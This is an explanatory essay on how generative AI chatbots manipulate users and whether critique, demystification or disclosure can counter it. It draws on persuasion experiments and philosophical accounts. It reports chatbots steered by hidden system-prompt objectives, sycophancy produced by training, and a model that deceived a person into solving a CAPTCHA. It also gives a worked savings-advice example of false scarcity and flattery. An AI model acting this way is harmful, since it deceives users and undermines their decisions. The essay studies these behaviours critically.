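# Manipulation by generative AI, and whether critique, demystification and exposure can counter it

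## How generative AI influences people, and three proposed answers

Generative AI is software that produces text, images or sound on request. The most familiar kind is the chatbot, which runs on a large language model, a statistical model that has learned from enormous amounts of text how to compose a reply piece by piece. People use chatbots to draft essays, write computer code, and ask about money, illness, politics and quarrels with friends, and the answers affect what they think and do. Much of this influence is harmless or useful. Scholars call some of it manipulation, meaning influence that is objectionable because of how it works on a person, though they disagree about what makes it objectionable. A related charge is exploitation, which means using a person's weakness or need to influence them, or taking unfair advantage of it.

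A common proposal for dealing with both is to make the influence visible. The idea is that a chatbot loses its influence over people if they know it is a machine, understand how it works, can name its techniques or have learned to question what it tells them. How plausible this is depends partly on how chatbots influence people.

### Where the steering comes from

The most direct way to make a model influence people is to instruct it to. A company that builds a product on a language model writes a system prompt, a block of text that the model receives before the user's messages and that the user normally doesn't see. This text affects every reply. It can set a tone or restrict the topic, and it can just as easily set a hidden objective, a goal that the system pursues without the user's knowledge. Writing one takes no technical skill. For an experiment on everyday advice in *The Hidden Puppet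 Master*, Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues (2026) told the model "You have a hidden incentive and you MUST NOT reveal it", and then stated the incentive.

Selling products is an obvious motive for manipulation. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) secretly marked a random fifth of a book catalog as sponsored, then asked 2,012 regular e-book readers to pick a book that they would actually receive. When people used an ordinary search page that ranked sponsored titles near the top, 22.4% chose one, about what chance would produce. The figure was 26.8% with a chatbot that merely displayed the sponsored titles first, and 61.2% with a chatbot prompted to persuade. Fewer than one in four people in that last group reported noticing any bias. Most of the increase therefore came from the instruction to persuade rather than from conversation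 itself. Many companies have begun to place sponsored content in AI chats or to put AI sales agents on their websites, according to Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) in the *International AI Safety Report*, a review of the evidence by more than 100 experts.

A second route to influence doesn't require anyone to instruct the model. After a model has learned from text, developers ask people to compare or rate its replies, then train it further so that it is more likely to produce the kind they preferred. People often prefer replies that agree with them, so this training can lead to sycophancy, the tendency of an AI system to agree with and flatter users even when they are wrong. Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026) point out in *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* that this sort of influence is especially hard for users to recognize, because it comes from an opaque training process and can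 arise without anyone intending it.

The design of a product can also influence its users. Developers who judge success by how long people stay and how often they return tend to keep features that increase either. Bengio and colleagues cite several studies in which products optimized for engagement, including some companion apps, fostered psychological dependence or reinforced harmful beliefs. In *The Ethics of Generative AI*, the philosopher Klenk (2025) argues that interface features such as fluent conversation, apparent memory and a synthetic voice invite users to experience the output as though someone had meant it. He calls this "experience-as-real" and holds that it does not require users to believe that the machine understands or is conscious.

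In practice, these routes occur together. A companion app may have a system prompt that sets its personality, a model whose training favored agreeing with users, and a business that depends on subscription renewals.

### How to read the numbers

Most of the evidence in this field comes from experiments that randomly assign some participants to talk to a persuasive chatbot and others to talk to a neutral one or none. Random assignment makes the groups alike on average at the start, so a later difference larger than chance would readily produce (a "statistically significant" one) points to the chatbot as the cause. If participants chose for themselves, a difference might only reflect who chose which chatbot; people who seek investment tips from a chatbot, for example, may have liked risk all along. Many researchers also preregister their studies, which means that they file their hypotheses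 and planned analyses before collecting the data. This stops them from picking out afterwards whichever measure happened to give a striking result, but it does not improve a weak design.

These experiments usually measure belief shift. A participant rates agreement with a statement from 0 to 100, has the conversation, and rates the statement again; someone who goes from 40 to 52 has shifted by 12 points. Ratings drift a little even when nobody tries to change them, so the relevant figure is the difference between the group's average shift and the control group's. A five-point difference may mean that everyone moved slightly or that a few people moved a lot.

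To compare studies, researchers often convert such differences into an effect size called Cohen's d, and the experiment by Shen and colleagues shows how. They had 1,035 people in the United States and Britain choose an everyday question about, say, finance, health or relationships, and discuss it for five to ten exchanges with GPT-4o, a model from OpenAI. Where the model had a hidden objective, beliefs moved toward it by 5.83 points on average. In the control groups, where the model had instructions to stay neutral, the average shift was 1.44. Individual shifts varied widely, with a standard deviation (roughly, the typical distance from the average) of about 22 points. Cohen's d is the difference between the averages divided by that spread:

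d = (5.83 − 1.44) / 22 ≈ 0.20

By convention, an effect size of 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large. According to the ranking statistics in the same paper, if we pick one person at random from each group, the one who faced a hidden objective shows the larger shift about 55% of the time. If there were no effect, this would be 50%.

The small pooled figure combines two quite different results. Some hidden objectives were harmful, such as steering people toward spending money, and others were benign, such as pointing them to cheaper alternatives. Harmful objectives moved beliefs by about 10 points, a d of roughly 0.4 against the same control groups. Benign ones produced no reliable movement in the intended direction. Shen and colleagues' explanation is that benign objectives pushed people toward views many of them already held, which left less room to move, so the difference doesn't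 show that harm is persuasive in itself.

### How strong the evidence is

An earlier trial looked at choices as well as beliefs. Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, gave 233 participants either shopping decisions, such as which fitness tracker to buy, or emotional ones, such as how to handle criticism at work. Each decision had one good option and three harmful ones. The manipulative chatbot, again GPT-4o, had a prompt that awarded it 100 points if the user ended up favoring a particular harmful option, 50 for another harmful option, and none for the good one. In the emotional decisions, participants switched to a harmful option in 42.3% of cases, compared with 12.8% with a neutral chatbot. For the shopping decisions, the figures are 61.4% and 28.3% in the paper's results section, but 62.3% and 35.8% in its abstract. The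 reported effect size (h = 0.68, where h is the counterpart of d for percentages) fits the first pair.

Two other findings from this trial are relevant to whether visibility can help. Giving the chatbot a catalog of established psychological tactics did not raise the rate of harmful switches above what the hidden objective alone produced. More than 86% of the people who dealt with the manipulative chatbot described it as helpful. However, the sample was small, and the scenarios were invented, so participants had no money at stake.

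The largest body of data concerns politics. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three preregistered experiments with 76,977 British adults. The researchers prompted 19 language models to argue for a set position on one of 707 issues. Across conditions, the conversations moved opinion by an average of 9.4 points relative to a control group, and the researchers estimated that the most persuasive combination of model, training and prompt would move it by 15.9. A month later, between 36% and 42% of the effect of a conversation with GPT-4o remained.

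Tailoring arguments to the individual added less than half a point to the models' persuasive effect. Prompts that used storytelling or moral appeals persuaded less than a plain instruction to supply facts and evidence, and models tended to be more persuasive when they made more checkable claims. Training could strengthen the effect. The researchers built a second model to predict which of a dozen candidate replies would shift the listener most. Always sending that reply raised the effect of a small, freely available model from about 6 points to about 9, on a par with a version of GPT-4o.

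Accuracy fell when models were told to use information. For one version of GPT-4o, 62% of claims were accurate under that instruction, compared with 78% under other instructions. Yet the false claims do not seem to explain the persuasion, because when the researchers told one model to fabricate, it made more false claims but convinced no more people. Someone watching for flattery and emotional pressure would find little of either in a conversation like this, and it is debatable whether persuading people with many mostly true statements is manipulation at all.

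Later work makes it hard to dismiss these effects as weak. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) set AI systems against 56 elite competitive debaters, who chose the issues, prepared in advance and could earn cash bonuses. The AI moved opinion 4.6 points further than the debaters did. This advantage disappeared when the researchers limited an AI system to human typing speed and message length and compared it with debaters who had since been coached. That again suggests that the quantity of information matters. In a separate experiment, AI was more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations for a charity.

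A February 2026 review by Bengio and colleagues reports that many experiments show AI can change beliefs at least as well as people without special expertise can. It finds much less systematic evidence that AI manipulation is widespread outside experiments, or that it works better there than material written by people. The review gives reasons why these claims might not hold: getting a message in front of people often costs more than producing it, being wrong has more serious consequences in life than in a survey, and people hear competing views. Studies of book choices and charity donations published since then come somewhat closer to real-world conditions because participants had something real at stake, but the researchers still arranged the encounters.

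*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026), which covers experiments on finance, health and public policy in the United States, Britain and India, separates efficacy (how far a model's manipulation moves people) from propensity (how often the model manipulates). The experiments on hidden objectives establish the efficacy of models acting on instructions, but provide very little evidence about propensity. This gap matters for sycophancy in particular, and the control groups don't fill it. The neutral chatbots were explicitly instructed to be balanced or unbiased, while an ordinary chatbot whose training favors agreement may have no such instruction.

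### One saver, three chatbots

Suppose that someone has $20,000 in a savings account and asks a chatbot what to do with it. The story can go three ways.

**The secret seller.** A firm that sells risky investment products runs the chatbot and has instructed it to steer savers toward them without mentioning the firm's interest. The advice looks impartial to the saver, but the chatbot keeps rating the risky product slightly above the alternatives.

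**The open commission.** The chatbot first tells the saver that its operator earns a commission on every sale. It then says that people the saver's age are already buying, that the offer closes on Friday and that those who waited last time regretted it. These remarks make the saver afraid of missing out, even though the saver knows who profits.

**The agreeable chatbot.** The saver is already tempted to put the whole sum into a single cryptocurrency and tells the chatbot so. Nobody has anything to sell, but the chatbot calls the plan bold and well thought out because training on user approval has made such replies more likely. If the saver had wanted to leave the money where it was, the chatbot would have praised that too.

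Sabour, Shen and their colleagues tested hidden objectives much like the secret seller's. In one arm of the bookshop experiment, which roughly parallels the open commission, Salvi and colleagues labeled the sponsored titles and warned participants beforehand, while the chatbot still tried to persuade them. None of the experiments described so far tests the agreeable chatbot.

### Critique, demystification and exposure

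Proposals to make influence visible have many names, and writers often conflate them. They fall into three kinds, each based on a different idea of why influence works.

Critique is the reflective examination of a system or message for the interests and assumptions behind it. A person thinking critically about a chatbot's savings advice asks who built the chatbot, how it makes money, and why the conversation treats "what should I do with my savings?" as a question about which product to buy. Critique assumes that influence works because people take what is in front of them as given, and that reflection lets them choose whether to accept it. It requires the most of people, since they have to do the examining themselves and keep doing it. It also assumes that they act on their judgment once they exercise it.

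Demystification means explaining how a system works so that it no longer seems to have a mind or special authority. The saver learns that a language model generates likely text, that fluent prose is no sign of financial knowledge, and that the chatbot's warmth comes from training. On this view, people trust the chatbot as they would a knowledgeable friend because they have a false belief about what it is, and they will stop once that belief is corrected. But if Klenk is right that people can experience the output as someone's words without believing that it is, correcting the belief may leave much of the influence in place.

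Exposure means telling people that they are being influenced, by whom, for what purpose or by which tactic. It assumes that they lack a particular fact and will discount the message once they learn it. An identity disclosure reveals only that the speaker or the content is AI, while an intent disclosure reveals what the system has been told to achieve. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) tested both, showing some participants an "AI-generated content" badge and others a notice that the chatbot "is instructed to change your opinion." A tactic disclosure names the technique used in a given message. The interface built by Smith and colleagues does this by highlighting a phrase, identifying it as flattery or false scarcity, and explaining which hidden incentive it may serve. Results so far are mixed. Belief shift was 78% smaller with that interface, but the labels and warning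 in the bookshop produced no statistically significant drop in sponsored choices.

The secret seller is an obvious target for exposure, because the method depends on the saver not knowing a fact. When the commission is open, the saver already knows the most important fact, and only the tactic remains to be disclosed. Exposure is harder to apply to the agreeable chatbot. A notice could warn that the model tends to agree with whoever is talking to it, but it could not reveal a plan or a beneficiary behind this particular advice, because there is none. Some would say that nobody has manipulated the saver in this case, and whether they are right depends on what manipulation is.

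## Manipulation as hidden influence or bypassed reason

Two ideas of manipulation shape much of the writing on AI. One is that manipulation is influence its target is unaware of, and the other is that it bypasses or overpowers the target's reasoning. The choice between them affects what exposure can achieve, because telling people about an influence ends its secrecy but may not weaken its effect on their reasoning.

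### Influence the target is unaware of

Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum's *Online Manipulation* (2019) gave the hidden-influence account its best-known form. It compares manipulation with persuasion and coercion. Someone who persuades offers reasons or incentives that the other person can weigh and turn down. Someone who coerces removes every acceptable option but one, though the victim still understands the situation. People who hand over a wallet at gunpoint, for example, know why they did it. Manipulation interferes with the process of choosing itself, and it can do this only while the target doesn't notice. An influence counts as hidden if the person is not conscious of it, or if it undermines the assumptions that would normally let the person detect it.

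Susser and colleagues write that what matters is "not rationality but awareness," and they illustrate this with a martini lover who ought not to drink. In one version, friends put the finest martinis in front of him. He may give in, but he knows what they are doing, so they have not manipulated him. In the other, friends who know that he worries about his weight post articles about the calories in alcohol where he is sure to see them. He stays sober without suspecting a plan. These friends have manipulated him, even though the articles may be accurate and he agrees that he shouldn't drink.

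They reason that people can take account of an influence they know about. Once the drinker sees what his friends want, he can weigh it with everything else, and whatever he decides is his own decision. If he doesn't know about the influence, he ends up acting on someone else's reasons. This harms his autonomy, his capacity to make his own choices, even if he would have made the same choice anyway.

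This account also has conditions that are hard to apply to software. Somebody must intend the influence to be hidden. It must also affect someone's decision, or it is only attempted manipulation. Outsiders can rarely establish either point, so Susser and colleagues mostly discuss manipulative practices, meaning strategies that a reasonable person would expect to result in manipulation. Such practices usually exploit a weakness and often target it in a particular individual, but only hiddenness is necessary.

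### What has to be hidden

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein objected that nobody can say what must be revealed before an influence stops being hidden. If a government puts graphic warnings on cigarette packs, must it also explain the psychology that makes them work? Susser and colleagues answer that a rough understanding is enough. Smokers can tell that health officials are using fear and disgust to put them off smoking. The influence would be hidden if the alcohol lobby had bribed officials to introduce the warnings so that smokers would take up drinking.

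People have had less practice forming such a rough understanding of chatbots. Klenk (2024), in *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation*, raises the important question of whether the hidden element is supposed to be the intended outcome, the psychological mechanism or the way the influence was generated.

Smith and colleagues define AI manipulation as covert steering toward an objective hidden from the user. By this definition, every chatbot with a hidden objective is manipulative, including a health service's chatbot that quietly steers smokers toward quitting. Disclosing the objective would be a complete remedy, because a chatbot that declares its aim would not count as manipulative, whatever tactics it uses.

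If influence counts as hidden whenever people don't understand its mechanism, nearly every chatbot manipulates, because few users could explain why a fluent, confident reply convinces them. Hackenburg and colleagues needed tens of thousands of participants to learn that models persuade mainly by supplying information, so an ordinary user could hardly have known it. This reading is less sweeping if people need only a rough understanding of the mechanism. Most people recognize a sales deadline as a pressure tactic, though far fewer know that a chatbot's praise may be a by-product of training.

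Defining manipulation by a hidden machine origin gives the strangest results. An accurate bus timetable would be manipulative if a language model had written it and nobody had said so. A chatbot that identified itself as one could never manipulate anyone, so disclosing its identity would solve the whole problem, even in the case of the secret seller.

The aim is the most plausible of these candidates and best fits the story of the alcohol lobby, but it isn't the only defensible one. Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023) add in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* that people may not know how a system was trained or how it makes decisions, and they doubt that one answer will suit every context.

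### Influence that gets around reasoning

The other account starts from the quality of a person's thinking. *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes rational persuasion from manipulation. It defines both as generative AI output that is likely to shape, reinforce or change what people do, believe or prefer. Rational persuasion does this by giving them relevant facts, sound reasons or other trustworthy evidence. Manipulation does it by exploiting heuristics (mental shortcuts) and cognitive biases (the predictable errors these shortcuts can cause), or by misrepresenting information, in ways likely to "subvert or degrade" a person's decision-making.

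This definition doesn't require the influence to be hidden, although Susser co-wrote the paper and it quotes his earlier definition with approval. The definition also doesn't require proof that anyone intended the effect or that the attempt worked, which makes it much easier to apply to a chatbot's replies.

El-Sayed and colleagues borrow a distinction from the bioethics literature between bypassing reason and countering it. An influence bypasses reason when it works outside a person's awareness. It counters reason when it stirs up an emotion or desire that the person is aware of but that conflicts with their better judgment. This second category allows for manipulation that is not hidden. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* includes continual nagging and threatening to sulk, which are both hard to miss, in its list of tactics that one could reasonably call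 manipulation.

An appeal to emotion doesn't have to bypass reason. In a 1996 account that Susser and colleagues call the most systematic, the philosopher Robert Noggle compared belief, desire and emotion to levers with ideal settings. Beliefs should be true, desires should be for things we have reason to want, and emotions should suit the situation. A manipulator pushes a lever away from its ideal setting by lying, tempting or provoking. It is therefore acceptable to frighten someone about a real danger but not about a trivial one. Noggle judges the settings by the manipulator's own standards, so an adviser who sincerely overrates cryptocurrency doesn't manipulate clients by passing on the enthusiasm. It is hard to say what the equivalent of sincerity would be in a language model.

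Critics say that the idea of bypassed reason covers both too much and too little. Klenk points out that we often accept what a credible witness tells us without consciously weighing it, and nobody calls that manipulation. Charm and peer pressure, on the other hand, can be manipulative without seeming to bypass reason. El-Sayed and colleagues avoid part of this problem by requiring that the influence also be likely to damage the person's decision-making, but that raises the question of how much damage is too much. Sunstein faced the same difficulty when he defined manipulation as influence that does not "sufficiently" engage a person's capacity for reflection. Susser and colleagues replied that what counts as sufficient is a question about values.

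The two accounts also locate the harm differently from most content rules, which deal with outcomes. For El-Sayed and colleagues, manipulation damages how a person decides even when the result is good, while rational persuasion can lead to a bad result without doing that damage. For example, someone might follow excellent advice and cook a nutritious meal for a child without knowing that the child is allergic to an ingredient.

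### Six mechanisms

El-Sayed and colleagues list six mechanisms by which a chatbot can persuade and rank them by the risk they pose to a person's decision-making process. Deception and lack of transparency rank highest. In one case they cite, a language model got a person to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to keep bots out, by posing as a human with a visual impairment. What they call manipulative strategies rank next, such as fearmongering, gaslighting (making people doubt their own sense of reality) and social pressure. A chatbot can apply social pressure by telling users that their friends would disapprove.

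Three mechanisms fall in the middle. Anthropomorphism makes a chatbot seem human; even the words "I" and "me" can suggest that it has an inner life. Trust and rapport, built through politeness, flattery and sycophancy, make people more receptive to both good and bad arguments. Alteration of the choice environment means arranging or framing the options, for instance by describing a medical treatment by how many patients survive instead of how many die. Any conversation has to present information in some order, so this is objectionable only when it exploits a bias or distracts from what matters most.

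Personalization ranks lowest. Mentioning a train's speed to someone in a hurry and its low emissions to someone worried about the climate gives each a relevant reason to take it. Personalization becomes dangerous when combined with other mechanisms, as when a chatbot tells scare stories to a person prone to anxiety. El-Sayed and colleagues concede that the ranking is inexact.

In the trial by Sabour and colleagues, a catalog of tactics had no measurable effect beyond that of a hidden objective, which raises some doubt about how much a list of techniques explains. The objective may matter more than the technique, or the model may already have been using such techniques without the catalog.

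### Influence that nobody intended

Both accounts have the most difficulty with influence that no person planned. Carroll and colleagues concentrate on such cases and describe manipulation by AI systems along four dimensions: incentives, intent, covertness and harm. They don't combine the four into a definition because each raises problems.

A system has an **incentive** to behave in a certain way when that behavior increases its reward in training. One way to find incentives is to draw a diagram with arrows from causes to effects. If a path leads from the system's actions to its reward by way of a person's beliefs, the system has an incentive to influence those beliefs. Training on human ratings creates a short path of this kind, because the reply affects the rater's opinion, which determines the reward. Carroll and colleagues suggest that this may be why models often sound authoritative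 when they are wrong, since a confident tone can win a rater's approval for a false answer. But an incentive doesn't guarantee the behavior, because training may never lead the system to it.

Carroll and colleagues use **intent** to pick out the systems that reliably act on such incentives. They say that a system intends a behavior if we can understand the system as reasoning or planning about how the behavior affects some objective. They stress that this implies nothing about whether the system has a mind and doesn't excuse its designers.

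Intent is hard to establish. One formal test requires that the system performed the action, that it had alternatives, and that none of them scored better by the system's own model of the world and its own measure of success. Researchers can't read that model or that measure directly off a language model. Another approach is to change the effects of a system's actions and see whether it adapts. Researchers could, for instance, confront a sales chatbot with simulated savers who distrust deadlines. If it dropped the deadlines and found another way to push the same product, that would be evidence of intent. There is no agreement on how much evidence is enough.

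Leaving out intent also creates a problem, because a system that tried something manipulative once, at random, would count as a manipulator. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023) uses the same notion of intent to interpret the European Union's ban on "purposefully" manipulative techniques, so that the ban covers systematic patterns but not accidents.

Carroll and colleagues define **covertness** as the degree to which people are unaware of how a system is trying to change them. It is hard to measure because asking people whether they noticed an influence may prompt them to say yes. To assess **harm**, researchers must compare what happened with what would have happened otherwise, since people also change their minds without chatbots. They must also decide which changes are for the worse, and that involves contested values.

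### The savings chatbots under each account

The accounts give the following verdicts on the three chatbots that advise someone with $20,000 in savings.

| Is it manipulation? | Secret seller | Open commission | Agreeable chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden aim | Yes | No | No, unless winning approval counts as an aim |
| Hidden mechanism | Yes | Not if the saver recognizes the pressure | Only if someone intends to hide the source of the praise |
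| Hidden machine origin | No | No | No |
| Bypassed or countered reason | Yes, if the ratings are slanted | Yes | Probably |
| Four dimensions of Carroll and colleagues | High on covertness, with clear human intent | Low on covertness | Clear incentive, doubtful intent |

The accounts disagree even about the secret seller if the risky product really is the best choice for this saver and everything the chatbot says about it is true and relevant. By the definitions of El-Sayed and colleagues, the chatbot's pitch is rational persuasion. On the hidden-influence account it is still manipulation because the influence is hidden, as it was with the calorie articles.

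The two accounts disagree most about the case in which the chatbot declares its commission. Susser and colleagues discuss a similar case, in which the Uber app lines up a driver's next ride before the current one ends. Drivers may feel pressured, but they understand what is happening, so this is not clearly manipulation. By the same reasoning, a saver who buys because of the Friday deadline has acted on a bad reason, but freely. If the deadline is invented, however, the chatbot is deceiving the saver, and nearly all deception is manipulation on this account. For El-Sayed and colleagues, the appeals to fear and to what other people are doing are clear examples of manipulative strategies, even when the chatbot declares its commission.

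Carroll and colleagues suggest that an influence people know about is persuasion if they accept it and coercion if they don't. The frightened saver fits neither description well, because such a person may resent the pressure but still have every option open, including leaving the money where it is.

The agreeable chatbot raises the question of whether manipulation needs a manipulator. Susser and colleagues require someone who intends to hide the influence, and there may be no such person here, unless the company knew that its chatbot praised every plan and kept quiet because praise sells subscriptions. Noggle's account has the same gap, since nobody is trying to move the saver's levers. The definition used by El-Sayed and colleagues doesn't require such a person. It covers misrepresentation, such as calling a reckless plan well thought out, and it covers reinforcing a belief as well as changing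 one. The chatbot itself praises whatever the saver favors, so if it is pursuing anything, it is approval rather than a particular investment.

### Ending manipulation and ending influence

If manipulation is hidden by definition, then exposing it ends it. This follows from the definition alone, so no experiment is needed to show it and none could refute it. But it does not let us predict what people will do once they know about the influence.

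Suppose the chatbot in the experiment by Shen and colleagues had announced its objective, and beliefs had still moved 4.39 points further than in the control groups. If influence is manipulative because its aim is hidden, the chatbot would no longer have been manipulating anyone, even though it influenced them just as much. The bookshop experiment came close to this, since the labels and warning made no clear difference.

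In a companion paper, *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (2019), Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum write that merely notifying people that they are targets does not neutralize the effects. People would also need to know who the manipulator is, which strategies are in use and why. This could mean that a bare notice leaves part of the influence hidden. But that reading would let someone explain away every failed disclosure by insisting that people who were still influenced can't have been fully aware. The claim that awareness frees people would then also be true by definition. To test it, researchers have to decide beforehand what participants must know, check that they know it, and only then measure how far their beliefs or choices shift.

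On the bypassed-reason account, exposure is not guaranteed to work. A saver may read and understand the notice about the commission and still buy on Thursday night out of fear of missing out. The chatbot has then manipulated a fully informed person. The disclosure would have prevented this only if it had changed how the saver made the decision.

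## Manipulation as indifference and as exploitation

Accounts that define manipulation as hidden influence or as bypassing reason focus on the person being influenced. Klenk focuses on the influencer and asks why they chose their method. Other philosophers start from the weakness or need that the influencer exploits. On either approach, manipulation doesn't have to be hidden from its target.

### Indifference to reasons

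Klenk's *(Online) Manipulation* (2022) defines manipulation as using a method to get a person to do, think or feel something while disregarding whether that method shows the person any reasons there may be for it. A chatbot that recommends a fund by explaining its low fees shows the saver a reason to buy. If it instead says that the saver's neighbors own the fund, and does so only because such remarks increase sales, it is manipulating the saver, even if the fund is an excellent choice.

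Klenk at first called this "careless" influence. He later switched to "indifferent", because many manipulators plan carefully and are careless only about whether the other person sees a reason. Some of them do care whether good reasons exist. For example, parents may know that a child has good reason to go to bed and still use a trick, because tricks work faster than explanations. By Klenk's definition this is manipulation, though he suspects it is often permissible.

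Sound arguments can also be manipulative. In *Rethinking Manipulation* (2024), Klenk borrows a case from the philosopher Moti Gorin about a politician who offers voters rational arguments only because she expects them to win the election. She would use slogans if slogans worked better. The study by Hackenburg and colleagues presents a similar case, since the researchers told models to persuade people and the models did so mainly by supplying facts. If the models supplied facts only because facts persuade people, the conversations were manipulative by Klenk's definition, even where every fact was true.

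This verdict is surprising because the politician's voters received good arguments and could check them, so it is hard to say what she did to them. Klenk defines the manipulative act, and he concedes that his definition leaves open what it is for someone to have been manipulated. A person can therefore be the target of a manipulative act and receive only good reasons.

### Manipulation in plain sight

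Klenk argues that manipulation need not be hidden, beginning with cases where people can see what is happening to them. He describes a real-estate agent who fills a house with the smell of freshly baked cookies. Buyers may recognize the trick and warm to the house anyway. He also cites the "roach motel", a design that makes a subscription so tiring to cancel that customers give up, even though the obstacle is not secret.

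Other cases involve people who know each other. A father keeps telling his adult daughter that her parents will be sick with fear if she visits New York, and she cancels the trip out of guilt. An employee competes for a promotion with a recovering alcoholic. He drinks in front of her, offers her drinks and openly wants her to relapse, and eventually she does. Klenk adds an online example in which an expert in targeted advertising sees more and more advertisements for baby products as she approaches 30. She knows exactly how the targeting works and who profits, but she starts to doubt her decision not to have children.

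Defenders of the hidden-influence account can deny that these are cases of manipulation. Susser and colleagues already say this about the martini lover whose friends openly put drinks in front of him, a case very close to that of the recovering alcoholic. The rival's malice and the woman's addiction make her case worse, but don't make the influence more hidden. The two sides therefore have opposite intuitions about nearly the same story. One could also argue that the company in the subscription example obstructs its customers without manipulating them.

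Klenk accepts that he shouldn't rely only on intuitions about cases, so he offers another argument. Suppose a car salesman appeals to a buyer's pride by asking what colleagues will think when they see the car. If manipulation must be hidden, he has manipulated a buyer who misses the ploy but not one who sees through it, even though he did the same thing to both. Klenk objects that whether manipulation occurs would then depend on the victim's alertness, or on luck. Requiring manipulation to be hidden also suggests that victims who could have noticed the ploy are partly at fault. He worries that governments would then educate the public instead of regulating manipulators, because education is politically easier.

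The point about luck is weaker than it looks, because many words for influence depend on how the other person responds. A speaker hasn't persuaded an audience that remains unconvinced, for instance. Susser and colleagues can still say that the salesman attempted to manipulate the second buyer and that the attempt was wrong. The worry about responsibility is harder to answer, because if manipulation by definition ends when the target notices it, noticing it looks like the target's job.

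Klenk also quotes the philosopher Allen Wood, who finds it "more appalling than reassuring" that advertising can manipulate people without deceiving them. Wood seems to be using the word correctly, which suggests that manipulation doesn't have to be hidden.

### Systems built for effect

The indifference account is useful for software because it doesn't require anyone to want to deceive. Many website owners use a tool that shows different versions of a page to different visitors and automatically keeps whichever sells more. The winning page may contain a manipulative design that the owner never asked for and hasn't looked at. Accounts like Noggle's require someone to be pushing the target's beliefs or emotions away from their ideal settings, so on those accounts there is no manipulator here. For Klenk, this still counts as manipulation, since the design is on the page because it sells, whether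 or not it tells visitors anything worth knowing.

He extends this to systems by replacing a person's aims with a system's function, which doesn't require the system to have a mind. The function of YouTube's "watch next" feature is to keep people watching. It may recommend an extremist video to someone because the video is likely to hold their attention, regardless of whether they have a reason to watch it.

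The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists several other ways to deal with machines that have no intentions, such as denying that they can manipulate, saying that they do so only in a looser sense, or blaming designers who took too little care. The last option resembles the philosopher Marcia Baron's argument that a person can manipulate through a mixture of intent and recklessness, by wanting a result and not caring how they get it.

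In early 2024, Klenk treated systems optimized for influence as a likely future use of generative AI. Hackenburg and colleagues have since built one. It always sends the reply with the largest predicted effect, which makes it a pure case of indifference.

An ordinary chatbot is harder to classify. Its developers may reward accuracy and clear explanation as well as approval, in which case its replies partly reflect an aim of giving users good reasons. Klenk suggests comparing what the system produced with what it would have produced if its purpose had been to reveal reasons to this user. A large gap is a sign of indifference. He argues similarly that reminders from the meditation app Headspace are manipulative if its designers would have sent them to bring people back to the app even if they gave users no reason to meditate.

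Applying the test requires a standard for the ideal reply, but several different replies may be equally good at revealing reasons. It also requires facts about design decisions that companies rarely publish. Klenk acknowledges that his criterion needs more work before anyone can apply it reliably.

### The objection that it counts too much

Few sellers choose their methods in order to help buyers see their reasons. Shops play music, waiters smile, and brands hire athletes. Klenk accepts that his definition may class very many economic interactions as manipulative. AI makes this problem worse. In 2022 he suggested that most machines cannot grasp what a reason is, which would be an obstacle in principle to their influencing people without manipulating them. Two years later he described this as a risk for his view, because a definition that classes all generative AI as manipulative can't separate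 its legitimate uses from its illegitimate ones.

His main reply is that manipulation isn't wrong by definition. Calling an influence manipulative describes how it came about, and whether it was wrong is a separate question. Some philosophers accept this. Shlomo Cohen, for example, thinks that calming someone's insecurities by non-rational means so that a conversation goes more smoothly is manipulation, and he sees nothing bad in it.

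The problem with this reply is that, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, the more a definition covers, the less plausible it is to presume that everything it covers is wrong. People usually call something manipulation in order to criticize it. If a fraudulent text message and a waiter's smile both qualify, a regulator learns very little from hearing that a chatbot is manipulative.

Klenk's wording in *Rethinking Manipulation* allows a narrower reading. He asks whether the goal of revealing reasons plays "a decisive role" in the choice of method, which it can do alongside other goals. On this reading, a salesperson who wants the commission is not a manipulator if they would drop any pitch that left the customer misinformed. This excludes many honest sellers from the definition, and perhaps chatbots whose training penalizes misleading replies, but it does little to exclude the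 shop's music. Klenk still lists excessive breadth as a key challenge.

His account therefore needs a second account that explains when indifferent influence wrongs someone. Exploitation is an obvious candidate, but philosophers use the word for two different things.

### Using a weakness and taking unfair advantage

One definition of exploitation, from Wood's *Exploitation* (1995), is making use of a person, or of the person's capacities, by taking advantage of a vulnerability. Wood doesn't think exploitation is wrong by definition. He argues that we usually object to it because we find it shameful to treat others this way and degrading to be treated this way ourselves.

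Joel Rudinow built the same idea into a definition of manipulation in 1978. He held that people manipulate either by deceiving or by playing on a supposed weakness. Pressure counts as manipulation only if the manipulator aims it at a weakness that is supposed to make the target unable to resist. A threat to sulk, for example, is manipulative when aimed at a friend who can't bear disapproval. Playing on a weakness doesn't require secrecy.

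In the other sense, to exploit people is to take unfair advantage of them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Exploitation* (2001) starts from this definition and points out that using a weakness is often acceptable. A chess player, for example, does nothing wrong by attacking a gap in the opponent's defense. The wrong must therefore lie in the unfairness, and philosophers have tried to explain what makes taking advantage of someone unfair.

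Stanley Benn, whom the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes, thinks exploitation depends on the terms of an exchange. The victim has no reasonable alternative, and the exploiter gains out of proportion to what the victim gets. Benn adds that people who get what they desperately need at a fair price have not been exploited. *Exploitation and the Vulnerability Clause* (2014) discusses Mikhail Valdman's similar view that wrongful exploitation means extracting excessive benefits from someone who cannot reasonably refuse. Robert Goodin thinks exploitation is wrong because it breaches a duty to protect the vulnerable.

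Either kind of exploitation can occur without the other. Someone might play on a friend's vanity to get him to see a doctor about a suspicious mole. This uses the friend's weakness to influence him but takes no unfair advantage of him. A pharmacist who owns the only supply of a drug and charges a dying customer fifty times its cost does take unfair advantage, but without interfering with the customer's reasoning, since paying is the rational thing to do.

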